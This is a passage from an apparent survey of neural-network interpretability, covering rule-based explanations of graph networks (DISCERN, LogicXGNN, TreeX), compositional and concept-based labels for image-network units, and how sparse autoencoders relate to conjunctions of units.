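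Closeness alone could favor chemically unrealistic graphs, so DISCERN adds a realism score. The score is higher when the graph's bonds join types of atom that often bond in the dataset, and when each atom has a typical number of bonds for its type. Having too few bonds lowers the score less than having too many, because a fragment is only part of a molecule. In the experiments, closeness and realism have equal weight.

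There are far too many possible graphs to try them all, so DISCERN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each point in the search tree is a graph, and each of its children has one more edge. The search repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the root, it moves to the most promising child until it reaches a graph that it has not yet extended.
2. It adds random edges until the graph reaches a limit on its diameter or size.
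3. It runs the result through the network and scores it.
4. It adds the score to the totals of all the graphs on the path back to the root.

"Most promising" means the highest value of

$$\frac{M_t}{n_t} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_t}}$$

where $M_t/n_t$ is the average score obtained through child $t$, $n_t$ is the number of attempts through it, and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is large for children that the search has rarely tried, which prevents it from settling too early. New edges may only attach near the outer rim, so the graph grows outwards and the search meets fewer duplicates. A run of 5,000 rounds takes 20 to 50 seconds per rule.

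### How close the generated graphs come

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used the same six datasets and networks as INSIDE-GNN. They compared DISCERN with random graphs, with the gSpan search for fragments, and with XGNN++, a version of XGNN they modified to target a rule instead of a class. XGNN++ could query the network as often as DISCERN. The table gives the average distance between a graph's activations and the rule's vector of zeros and ones, so lower is better. For XGNN++, it shows the best of three versions.

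| Dataset | Random | gSpan fragment | XGNN++ | DISCERN (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 4.18 | 3.52 | 4.09 | 3.11 |
| Aids | 4.12 | 3.62 | 3.97 | 3.18 |
| Mutagen | 4.63 | 3.90 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| BBBP | 4.34 | 3.47 | 4.15 | 3.15 |
| Proteins | 5.32 | (no result) | 5.15 | 4.42 |
| BA2 | 6.59 | (no result) | 5.58 | 4.61 |

DISCERN is closest on every dataset, on average about 12% closer than the best alternative. The gSpan search gave no result on Proteins and BA2, which have few or no node labels.

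These distances are hard to interpret on their own because they don't show whether a graph activates every unit in the rule. A graph that activated no units would be only $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ away from a six-unit rule, closer than any average in the table. Some values exceed 4.47, the largest possible distance between two vectors of 20 numbers from 0 to 1, so this test did not cap activations at 1. A required unit with activation 4 therefore counts as an error of 3, even though it satisfies the rule.

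Another test compared the graphs themselves by counting the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to graph size. On Mutagen, the distance from graphs generated with cross-entropy was 0.61 to ego-graphs that support the rule and 0.68 to random ones. With cosine, the distances were 0.65 and 0.66. The generated graphs are therefore only slightly more like real supporting neighbourhoods than like random parts of molecules, even when their activations fit well.

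### One rule, three different molecules

The examples for the two mutagenicity rules show how graph fragments help a reader. For one rule, both gSpan and DISCERN returned pieces of a bay region or K-region. XGNN++ returned unrealistic graphs or a single carbon atom.

One of DISCERN's graphs for this rule contains a hydrogen atom with two bonds, which is impossible in an ordinary molecule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that replacing it with two separate hydrogens gives similar activations. The activations are similar because a graph network passes information along bonds, and information from one atom along two routes looks much like information from two identical atoms. The realism score should have ruled this graph out if every hydrogen in the data has one bond. The same drawing appears in the shorter conference paper, *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, which describes a realism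 score based only on which types of atom bond with each other, so the drawing may date from that version.

For the other rule, gSpan returned nitrogen with two hydrogens, part of an amine group. DISCERN returned the same group using cross-entropy, ammonia using relative cross-entropy, and a vinylidene group using cosine. The vinylidene group contains carbon but no nitrogen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that all of these are toxic or belong to toxic structures. Each also has an atom bonded to at least two hydrogens, so the rule may respond to that simpler feature rather than to amines in particular. The gSpan fragment alone would not have suggested this. Testing more graphs with two hydrogens on other atoms would show whether this explanation is right.

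DISCERN fixes an important weakness of the earlier descriptions by measuring the network's response to each graph it proposes. But a single graph is only an example, since it does not show which of its atoms matter or what else would trigger the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may be too specific, and suggest a "wild-card" label for atoms whose type makes no difference. *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, a follow-up by Kamal, Vincent and colleagues from the same group, examines faster, heuristic searches for the rules and uses distances between graphs to link each rule to a representative graph.

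### From fragments to logical rules

More recent methods describe the whole decision with logical rules over fragments. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) begins with the hidden units, like INSIDE-GNN, but uses a decision tree to pick the few last-layer units that best predict the network's output, along with a threshold for each. Every node gets a short code that records which of these units are above their thresholds, and an identifier for the shape of its neighbourhood, ignoring labels. Each combination of code and shape is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a node. A second decision tree combines the predicates into rules for each class.

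At this point the rules are still unreadable, so LogicXGNN translates each predicate into properties of the input. In the worked example, two predicates have the same shape but different codes. A further decision tree finds that the central node has type A in one and type B in the other. In BBBP, where the task is to predict whether a molecule can enter the brain, one predicate requires either of two conditions at certain positions near the central atom:

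- exactly one oxygen, and at least one carbon-oxygen bond
- no oxygen, at least two carbon-oxygen bonds, and no carbon-nitrogen bond.

The oxygen count and the bond counts refer to different positions, so the conditions do not contradict each other. A single fragment could not express these conditions, which supports the idea that fragments are sometimes too crude to tell rules apart.

Geng and colleagues also criticise how two earlier methods, GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, measured success. Both learn abstract concepts, build formulas from them, and show the user one fragment per concept. But they check the formulas against the network using the concepts, not the fragments users see. On BBBP, GraphTrail's formulas agreed with the network 97% of the time when tested on concepts and 50% when tested on fragments. None of its BBBP fragments was chemically valid, so no molecule could match them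 and every molecule fell into the same class, which gives exactly 50% when both classes have equal weight. Geng and colleagues traced the invalid fragments to a function that attached atom types to the wrong nodes. GraphTrail's programmers had written the comment "Incorrect" above that function in the code.

Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, present TreeX, a competing method that groups nodes with similar hidden vectors and represents each group by a typical fragment. It then learns rules such as "fragment 1 or fragment 2, and not fragment 3", and gives each rule a vector and a weight. The weighted sum of the active rules' vectors replaces the network's pooling step. The network's final classifier turns this sum into class scores, so the rules reproduce the scores as well as the decision.

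The table shows how often each method's rules agree with the network, in percent.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN | TreeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (artificial graphs) | 31 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| Mutagenicity | 39 | 66 | 81 | 80 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 10 | 60 | 74 | 74 |
| BBBP | no rules | 50 | 85 | (not tested) |

LogicXGNN and TreeX perform about equally well on molecules. TreeX took around 30 seconds on Mutagenicity and LogicXGNN around ten minutes, but TreeX's agreement varied much more between runs. The TreeX figures weight every graph equally, while the others weight the classes equally, so small differences mean little. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths, which may overstate its performance.

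On Mutagenicity and BBBP, LogicXGNN's agreement is four to six percentage points lower than that of INSIDE-GNN's decision trees, which used counts of unreadable patterns. The networks and the weighting differ between the two, but the comparison suggests that rules can be readable without losing much accuracy.

TreeX also lets a user remove one rule and see how the class scores change. Removing the most important rules lowers the score of the predicted class, which Lu, Mills and colleagues take as evidence that the rules are functional units. However, this test changes the scores of the reconstruction, not those of the original network, which has its own pooling step and may compute the same scores differently.

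### Shorter rules and guaranteed rules

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) argue that because LogicXGNN relies on the exact shape of a neighbourhood, its fragments may include structure that is specific to individual nodes and irrelevant to the prediction. They instead compute, for each node, a minimal set of input features that is enough to preserve the predicted class, and build their rules from these sets. Their method applies to simple graph convolution networks, which have no ReLU between layers, so it analyses the inputs directly instead of using hidden activation patterns.

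*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) learns rules directly from the graphs, without a network. The rules include conditions such as "this local structure occurs at least twice". Such a model can be easier to read, but it cannot explain an already trained network.

All the agreement figures above are statistical, so a rule can hold on every test graph and fail on the next one. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) instead gives sound rules for networks that average over neighbours. A rule is sound if the network must make the stated prediction whenever the rule's conditions hold. These rules are often too large to read easily. One can shorten a rule by removing facts from the example behind it and recomputing the rule, which stays sound as long as the network still makes the prediction. Finding the shortest rule requires another search because there are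 many ways to choose which facts to remove.

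## How are units in image networks described with labelled concepts?

Graph fragments are easy to read because atoms come with labels. A photograph is only a grid of colour values, so a person or another program has to mark where objects such as rivers and sofas are before anyone can use them to describe a unit. These labels are then the basic terms of the feature language.

### Formulas over labelled pixels

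*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced the approach that most later work builds on. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The photographs came from the ADE20K collection, in which people have marked 1,105 concepts: scenes such as "street", objects such as "flower", parts such as "headboard", and colours.

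A convolutional unit, or filter, has a grid of activations, one for each region of an image. Mu and Andreas scale this grid up to give every pixel a value, and count the unit as active on the 0.5% of pixels with the highest values across all images. Each row of the activation matrix now represents a pixel. A description's score is the intersection over union (IoU), another name for the Jaccard index, of the pixels where the unit is active and the pixels that fit the description.

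An earlier method, Network Dissection, gave each unit the single label with the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas join labels into formulas with "and", "or" and "not". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they use beam search. It keeps the ten best single labels, extends each one with all the other labels in turn, keeps the ten best results, and repeats the last two steps until the formulas reach a maximum length.

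Unit 483 shows the steps:

| Description | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

The unit seems to respond to water that isn't blue. (Another figure in the same article gives the last formula a score of 0.13.)

Mean IoU across all units rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels, a gain of 68%. Some longer formulas corrected misleading labels. For example, Network Dissection labelled unit 106 a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-label formula has an IoU of 0.17 and includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excludes football fields.

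### How good is a score of 0.1?

An IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18. The score is low partly because the threshold makes each unit active on only 0.5% of pixels. A concept that covers 5% of pixels therefore cannot have an IoU above 0.1, even if the unit is never active outside it. This means a formula can score higher by excluding pixels where the unit's activation is below the threshold, as "AND NOT blue" may do.

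The fit is also loose by other measures. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) computed formulas of three labels for units in the same kind of network. On average, a formula covered 15% of the pixels where its unit was strongly active, and the unit was strongly active on 18% of the pixels that the formula covered.

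IoU almost inevitably rises somewhat as the maximum formula length increases, because a search that allows ten labels can still return a formula with one. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. Mu and Andreas also choose and score each formula on the same images, so some of the extra labels may fit chance patterns in those images.

They therefore inspected a random sample of 128 units by eye, and judged that 88 (69%) had a meaningful formula and the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Fifty of the 88 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". Another 28 had formulas like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpret the unit with that formula as a detector for vertical rails, a concept that nobody had labelled. The remaining ten responded to a narrower version of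 a labelled concept, like the unit for water that isn't blue. The rails interpretation has the same weakness as the V shape in cats and cars.

A close fit between units and their descriptions can go with either better or worse network accuracy. In the scene network, units with a higher IoU tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of −0.60. The descriptions for that network consist mostly of single words and word overlap, which are too simple for the task, so a unit that fits them well is probably relying on a shortcut.

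### Weaker activations

The top 0.5% of activations is a small part of what a unit does, so La Rosa and colleagues sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and search for a three-label formula for each range. To speed up the search, they use the size and position of each labelled area to estimate the highest IoU a candidate formula could have, and compute the exact score only for promising candidates. This cut the average number of exact computations per unit from 39,656 to 129, and the time from about an hour to under two minutes.

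Average IoU was highest for the weakest range of activations (0.27) and lowest for the strongest (0.09). But for 93% of units, the formula for the weakest range was generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from networks that had never been trained, so it is not evidence of what a unit has learned. IoU is high for the weakest range because weak activations and common colours are both spread over much of the image.

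The formulas often become more specific in the stronger activation ranges. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units match unrelated concepts in different ranges, as unit 368 does with windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic unless all five of its formulas were related. By this test, about 85% of the 128 units they inspected were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest activations. Both figures depend on personal judgement.

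Image networks thus give another reason to be cautious about INSIDE-GNN's threshold at zero.

### Better searches and new labels

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first search guaranteed to find the best formula among those built up one label at a time. Like the search in INSIDE-GNN, it uses upper bounds to rule out formulas that cannot be the best. To tighten these bounds, it counts pixels with exactly one label separately from pixels with several. Adding a label with "and" removes all the single-label pixels, and adding one with "or" adds up their counts, so the search only needs to estimate the effect on pixels with several labels.

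With 1,198 overlapping concepts, the search took about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as plain beam search. It found a different formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The scores hardly changed; for example, the average IoU of the affected units in ResNet-18 rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

However, two formulas with the same score can differ in meaning. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These cover the same pixels because no image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room. The first formula implies that the unit would ignore such a ball pit, and the second implies that it would respond to it. As with the polar bears and the temperature in May, we can't tell from the data which description is right.

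All these methods need someone to have marked every concept in every image. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on general tests of neuron labels, adds that the methods mainly suit convolutional units. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin remove the need for human marking. The user types a list of concepts, and a segmentation model marks the images by assigning each pixel to one of them. The user can then read the formulas, change the list, and run the search again.

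On ADE20K, the formulas based on these automatic labels scored about as well as those based on human labels. The average IoU for the weakest range of activations was 0.212 with automatic labels and 0.219 with human ones, and for the strongest range it was 0.079 with automatic labels and 0.070 with human ones. The higher score for the strongest range does not mean that the automatic labels are more accurate, because each formula is scored against the labels it was built from, and two neural networks may make similar mistakes about where an object is.

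### POEM: from filters to rules

The formulas so far describe what activates a unit, but not which decision the unit supports. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2023) connects the two with rules such as "if sofa then living room". This rule means that when an image contains a sofa and the network relies on the part showing the sofa, the network usually outputs "living room". Like an activation rule, it pairs a condition on the hidden layer with the network's output.

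POEM produces such rules in three steps.

1. **Name the filters.** A segmentation model marks the concepts in the images that the network is meant to classify. Each filter in the last convolutional layer gets the concept with the highest IoU, and POEM drops filters whose best IoU is below 0.04. Several filters can have the same concept.
2. **Decide which concepts mattered in each image.** For every pixel, POEM multiplies a filter's activation by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would raise the score of the predicted class. It credits the image with the concept if the concept covers at least half of the area where this product is largest.
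3. **Find rules.** The result is a table with one row per image, one column per concept and the network's prediction. POEM keeps the ten concepts most informative about the prediction, and applies three rule-finding methods: decision trees, explanation tables and interpretable decision sets.

Dadvar and colleagues tested POEM on a ResNet-18 that distinguished kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms, and on a VGG-16 that distinguished coffee shops from restaurants. They compared it with CNN2DT, an earlier method that names filters using a separate, already labelled image collection, checks only whether a filter is highly active, and builds a decision tree. They wrote their own version of CNN2DT because its code was not available to them.

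In the table, confidence is again the share of matching cases for which a rule holds, and information gain measures how much we can learn about the predictions overall from a set of rules.

| Method | Rooms: concepts per rule | Rooms: confidence | Rooms: information gain | Coffee shops: concepts per rule | Coffee shops: confidence | Coffee shops: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2DT | 2.34 | 0.94 | 660 | 3.25 | 0.70 | 62 |
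| POEM, decision tree | 1.52 | 0.91 | 1,038 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 80 |
| POEM, explanation tables | 3.61 | 0.89 | 1,045 | 4.17 | 0.73 | 103 |
| POEM, decision sets | 1.88 | 0.90 | 1,044 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 82 |

Confidence is about the same for both methods, but POEM's trees give shorter, more informative rules. The confidence of around 0.7 for coffee shops is modest because there are only two possible answers.

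POEM leads CNN2DT by much more on two other measures, but its design guarantees most of that lead. It only credits an image with a concept that is present and covers at least half of the area that mattered to the network. Every concept that POEM credited to an image was present in it, compared with 63% and 77% of CNN2DT's. POEM's concepts covered 67% and 75% of the important areas, compared with 7% and 12% for CNN2DT's.

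The examples are better evidence that POEM's extra checks are useful. CNN2DT used "bus" in its rules for rooms in a house, and found "toilet" in pictures of coffee shops, where some of the highlighted areas were coffee cups. These filters probably respond to buses and toilets in the separate collection, but those labels are useless for describing what the network does with pictures of rooms or cafés. POEM's best rules for rooms linked beds to bedrooms, sofas to living rooms, and work surfaces and tiles to kitchens, as a person would hope. Exceptions to a rule may also reveal labelling errors. Shelves usually indicate a coffee shop, but some images with shelves were labelled "restaurant", and Dadvar and colleagues suspect that those labels were wrong.

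POEM is the closest image counterpart to INSIDE-GNN. It names each filter separately and then looks for conjunctions of those names, whereas INSIDE-GNN first finds a conjunction of units and then describes it as a whole.

The order matters when filters are polysemantic. On the map of five groups, unit A is active for the centre, east, south and north, and its IoU with each is 0.25. POEM would have to label it with just one of these. If it labelled unit A "east" and unit B "west", their conjunction would be "east and west", which describes no point on the map. The units actually overlap on the centre, south and north. Dadvar and colleagues acknowledge that POEM assumes one concept per filter, and that some filters may learn several concepts or share a concept with other filters.

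### Concept Induction and two million classes

A list of 1,000 labels may not include the right one, as with the vertical rails. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) draw labels from a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia classes. They studied a late layer of a network that sorts ADE20K images into ten kinds of scene. The layer has 64 units, each with one value per image.

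For each unit, they collect a positive set $P$ of images that activate it to at least 80% of its highest value, and a negative set $N$ of images that reach at most 20%. They link each image to the hierarchy through the names of the objects in it, so an image that contains a door is linked to the class "door". No pixel masks are needed. A program called ECII then searches for a class expression $E$, which is a class or a combination of classes, that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. Its score is

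$$\mathrm{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : E \text{ fits } p\}| + |\{n \in N : E \text{ does not fit } n\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

High coverage is easy to reach when few images activate a unit strongly. Suppose five images are positive and 1,200 are negative. An expression that fits no image would still have a coverage of 1,200/1,205, or 0.996.

The second stage of the method is therefore more important. The researchers search Google Images for the label and run the new pictures through the network. They count the label as confirmed if more than 80% of the pictures activate the unit. Unit 1 was labelled "crosswalk", and 165 of 186 new pictures (89%) activated it. Unit 60 was labelled "paper towels and jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures activated it.

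In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal and colleagues compare three sources of labels. Concept Induction gave 20 units a confirmed label, with 19 distinct labels. CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to common English words using a model trained on images and text, gave 8 units one, with 5 distinct labels. The language model GPT-4 gave 27 units one, with 14 distinct labels. Many of GPT-4's labels were scenes such as "bathroom" and "living room", which were already among the network's outputs.

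Confirmation on new pictures is a stricter test than a high IoU on the images used in the search, but it does not show that a label is the best one. GPT-4 called unit 1 "street scene", and 92% of the pictures for that label activated it. Both labels were confirmed, and their rates of activation on other pictures were nearly the same, about 29% and 30%, so the test cannot determine whether the unit detects crosswalks in particular or streets in general.

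### A second image collection and the snowy mountain unit

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure on ten kinds of scene from another collection, SUN2012, using a different network, InceptionV3, again with a layer of 64 units. They confirmed labels for 32 units, which they compare with 19 on ADE20K. The paper is from a December 2025 conference, and 2026 is the date of the preprint.

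The improvement is smaller than the rise from 19 to 32, because 19 is the number of distinct labels and 32 is the number of units, which have only 24 distinct labels. The pass mark also changed from "more than 80%" to "at least 80%", and four of the SUN2012 units scored exactly 80%. With the original pass mark, SUN2012 would have 28 units with 20 distinct labels, compared with 20 units with 19 distinct labels on ADE20K. The results still support the claim that the method works on a second collection and network.

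Unit 0 in the new study has the label "snowy mountain". It was active on 95% of new pictures of snowy mountains, well above the pass mark, but also on about 53% of pictures found with other labels. The pass mark applies only to the first figure, so a unit that was active on every picture would pass with any label.

To see what this means for a reader, suppose that one image in ten shows a snowy mountain. When unit 0 is active, the probability that the image is one of these is

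$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.53} \approx 0.17$$

About five out of six images that activate unit 0 would not show snowy mountains. Even if half of all images showed snowy mountains, about a third of the images that activate the unit would not.

The label still has a basis, because in a separate batch of pictures the unit's median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for other pictures. Sen Sarma and colleagues test for such differences with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Unit 0 passed easily, as did 28 of the other confirmed units. The three that failed were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field". The snowy mountain label therefore describes what activates the unit strongly, but is a poor translation of "unit 0 is active" when any positive value counts as active.

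In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), Dalal and colleagues propose that each label should come with a measure of how often the unit activates on pictures without the labelled concept, at several thresholds. For one ADE20K unit labelled "skyscraper", this rate is 70% if any activation counts, 27% if only activations above a fifth of the unit's highest value count, and 7% if the threshold is two fifths. They give the rate for pictures of skyscrapers only at the lowest threshold, so it isn't clear how many of these the higher thresholds would miss.

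### What happens when several units must be active

Six units in the SUN2012 network have the label "snowy mountain", which suggests looking at them together. There are about $2^{64}$ possible sets of units in such a layer, and for this reason *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) left sets to future work. In their later account, Dalal and colleagues avoid the search by testing only units with related labels. They did this for four ADE20K units linked to skyscrapers:

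| Units that must all be active | Pictures of skyscrapers | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

These conjunctions of hidden units have a readable label and were tested on new pictures. If one image in ten showed a skyscraper, 17% of the images that activated unit 22 would show one, compared with 41% of the images that activated all four units. But requiring all four to be active misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers, mostly because of unit 26.

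The units partly share their false alarms. Units 22, 54 and 63 are active together on 29% of other pictures, compared with about 20% if their false alarms were independent. Adding more units with the same label therefore helps less than expected. A unit with a very different label might exclude more false alarms, as unit A did on the map by removing only the western group, but a search limited to related labels would leave it out.

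Dalal and colleagues also checked the four units on 1,050 ADE20K images, after paying people to add missing labels. Only 3% of the images without a skyscraper activated all four units. The rate was higher for pictures from a web search for "fire hydrant" or "soap dish", possibly because those pictures are unlike anything the network was trained on.

### Examples in place of words

*Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) presents Relaxed Decision Regions, a method that needs no labels. The method starts from one image and groups it with the images that differ from it in the on/off states of the fewest units, for a total of five to ten images. From the units that have the same state in all of these images, it selects about 9 to 15 whose shared state is least common in the rest of the data. The region consists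 of every image in which the selected units have those same states.

The selected states can be "off" as well as "on", so these patterns can express negation, which INSIDE-GNN's language lacks. Chang and colleagues describe a pattern by showing the images in its region. One region contained images from several classes, including "oboe" and "stage", and they summarise it as "a person with a stick". Another contained images of animals and gym equipment, with the legs highlighted.

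They also tested the method on networks trained only to distinguish cats from dogs. Between 35% and 41% of the images in a region showed the same breed as the starting image, depending on the network. When they instead took the images with the nearest on/off states, 30% to 33% matched, so selecting a subset of units helped somewhat.

The method can help explain mistakes, such as when a network classified a French bulldog as a Saluki, a long-legged breed. Chang and colleagues selected units that separated this image from correctly labelled French bulldogs, and the resulting region pointed to long legs. But viewers still have to put what they see into words, and two viewers may choose different words. Fischer and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the generated images in ExplaiNN.

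### One unit or a set

The methods differ in what they describe and in how much labelling they need:

| Method | What receives a description | Form of the description | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional Explanations | One unit | Formula over labels | Pixel masks |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | One unit in each of five activation ranges | Five formulas | Pixel masks |
| POEM | One filter at a time, then rules over the names | Rule that ends in a prediction | Masks from a segmentation model |
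| Concept Induction | One unit, with later tests of small groups | Class expression | Names of the objects in each image |
| Relaxed Decision Regions | A set of about 9 to 15 units | Example images | None |

None of these methods does quite the same for images as INSIDE-GNN does for graphs, but Mu and Andreas's search could be adapted to do so. Its input would be the pixels where every unit in a pattern is active, instead of the pixels where a single unit is active.

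Describing a conjunction of units would first require deciding what "active together" means in an image. A unit that detects wheels and a unit that detects windows may both be active whenever a car is present, but at different pixels. The conjunction would then hold for the whole image but at almost none of its pixels, so there would be almost no pixels for a pixel-level formula to describe. Labels for whole images would avoid this problem, but they could not show which part of the car each unit responds to.

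## Do sparse autoencoders remove the need to read conjunctions?

If an image network had one unit for skyscrapers, nobody would need the four-unit conjunction that Dalal and colleagues tested. A sparse autoencoder is meant to supply such units for a trained network, with each latent in its dictionary standing for one concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation vector. The encoder computes a score for each latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in $x$:

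$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

An activation function turns the scores $z$ into activations $a$, most of which are zero. The decoder uses these to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents plus an offset.

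In a ReLU autoencoder, $a_i = \max(0, z_i)$, and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is $\lambda$ times the sum of all activations, which pushes the autoencoder to use few latents. This penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose $x$ is exactly $s$ times the unit-length direction of one latent and the offsets are zero. With activation $a$, the loss is $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$. The activation is therefore $\lambda/2$ below its true value, or zero if the feature is weaker than $\lambda/2$.

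A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest scores, applies ReLU to them and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the reconstruction error alone. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) introduced this rule. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adopted it because it avoided the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty, set the number of active latents directly, and gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity.

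If four latents have scores 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, ReLU makes the first three active, while Top-K with $k = 2$ makes only the first two active. Under Top-K, the third latent would become active if either of the first two scores dropped below 0.5, whereas under ReLU, whether a latent is active depends only on its own score.

### The hope of one latent per concept

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) suppose that each activation vector is a sum of a few unknown network features. They aim for a dictionary that contains a latent with nearly the same direction as each of these features.

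They measured how readable the latents were by having a language model describe each one from text that activates it, then use the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Latents scored higher on average than the network's own units, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Individual scores varied widely. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

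One of the clearest latents in the study was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents covered the apostrophes in words like "they'll" and "don't". A reader has to join several latents with "or" to express "apostrophe" in this dictionary.

Much larger dictionaries followed. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses one with 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one of which appears to be devoted to the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionary includes many of the concepts one would expect, but some are missing.

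### Photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested how often a single latent is enough, using 15 concepts with known labels. Ten were classes of photographs from the Imagenette collection, such as "chain saw" and "tench", a freshwater fish. The other five were the star ratings of Yelp reviews, and the researchers split the reviews into sentences. They trained autoencoders of many sizes and sparsity levels on vectors that existing models had computed for these photographs and sentences. For each concept, they intersected the best latents one after another, as in their tests on two-dimensional clusters, up to 20.

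With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts reached their best F1 with several latents rather than one. Five latents raised F1 for "tench" from 0.446 to 0.768 in one autoencoder, and three raised F1 for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590. The count of 13 includes any improvement, however small.

When Zhang and colleagues compared both types of autoencoder, 12 of the 15 concepts scored best with a single Top-K latent. For "tench", one such latent scored 0.98. Choosing the right autoencoder can therefore remove the need for a conjunction, at least for concepts as distinct as these.

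More latents do not always help, because an intersection can lose members of the concept as well as outsiders. The table shows an invented example with 100 photographs of tench:

| Latents that must be active | Tench photographs matched | Other photographs matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 180 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 2 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 50 | 5 | 0.65 |

Latent 2 removes 160 wrong photographs and 10 right ones. Latent 3 removes 15 wrong ones and 30 right ones, so precision rises but recall falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

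There is a simple test for whether another latent is worth adding. If $T$ is the number of correct matches, $S$ the number of all matches and $C$ the size of the concept, then $F_1 = 2T/(S + C)$. Suppose a new latent removes $t$ correct and $f$ wrong matches. Comparing $F_1$ before and after shows that it rises exactly when

$$\frac{t}{t+f} < \frac{F_1}{2}$$

In words, the share of correct matches among everything removed must be less than half the current F1. For latent 2, that share is 10/170, or 0.06, well below the limit of 0.24. For latent 3, it is 30/45, or 0.67, above the limit of 0.40.

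In the sparsest autoencoders, F1 usually fell as soon as Zhang and colleagues added a second latent, because different latents tended to cover different parts of a concept. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rose and then fell. In dense autoencoders, where latents are broad and often active together, F1 rose slowly and many latents were needed.

### The conjunction hidden in a Top-K latent

A single Top-K latent can do well because its activity depends on every other latent's score. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input number $x$, three latents and $k = 2$:

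| Input | Score of latent 1 (always 1) | Score of latent 2 ($x + 2$) | Score of latent 3 ($-x + 2$) | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = -2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| $x = 0$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| $x = 2$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

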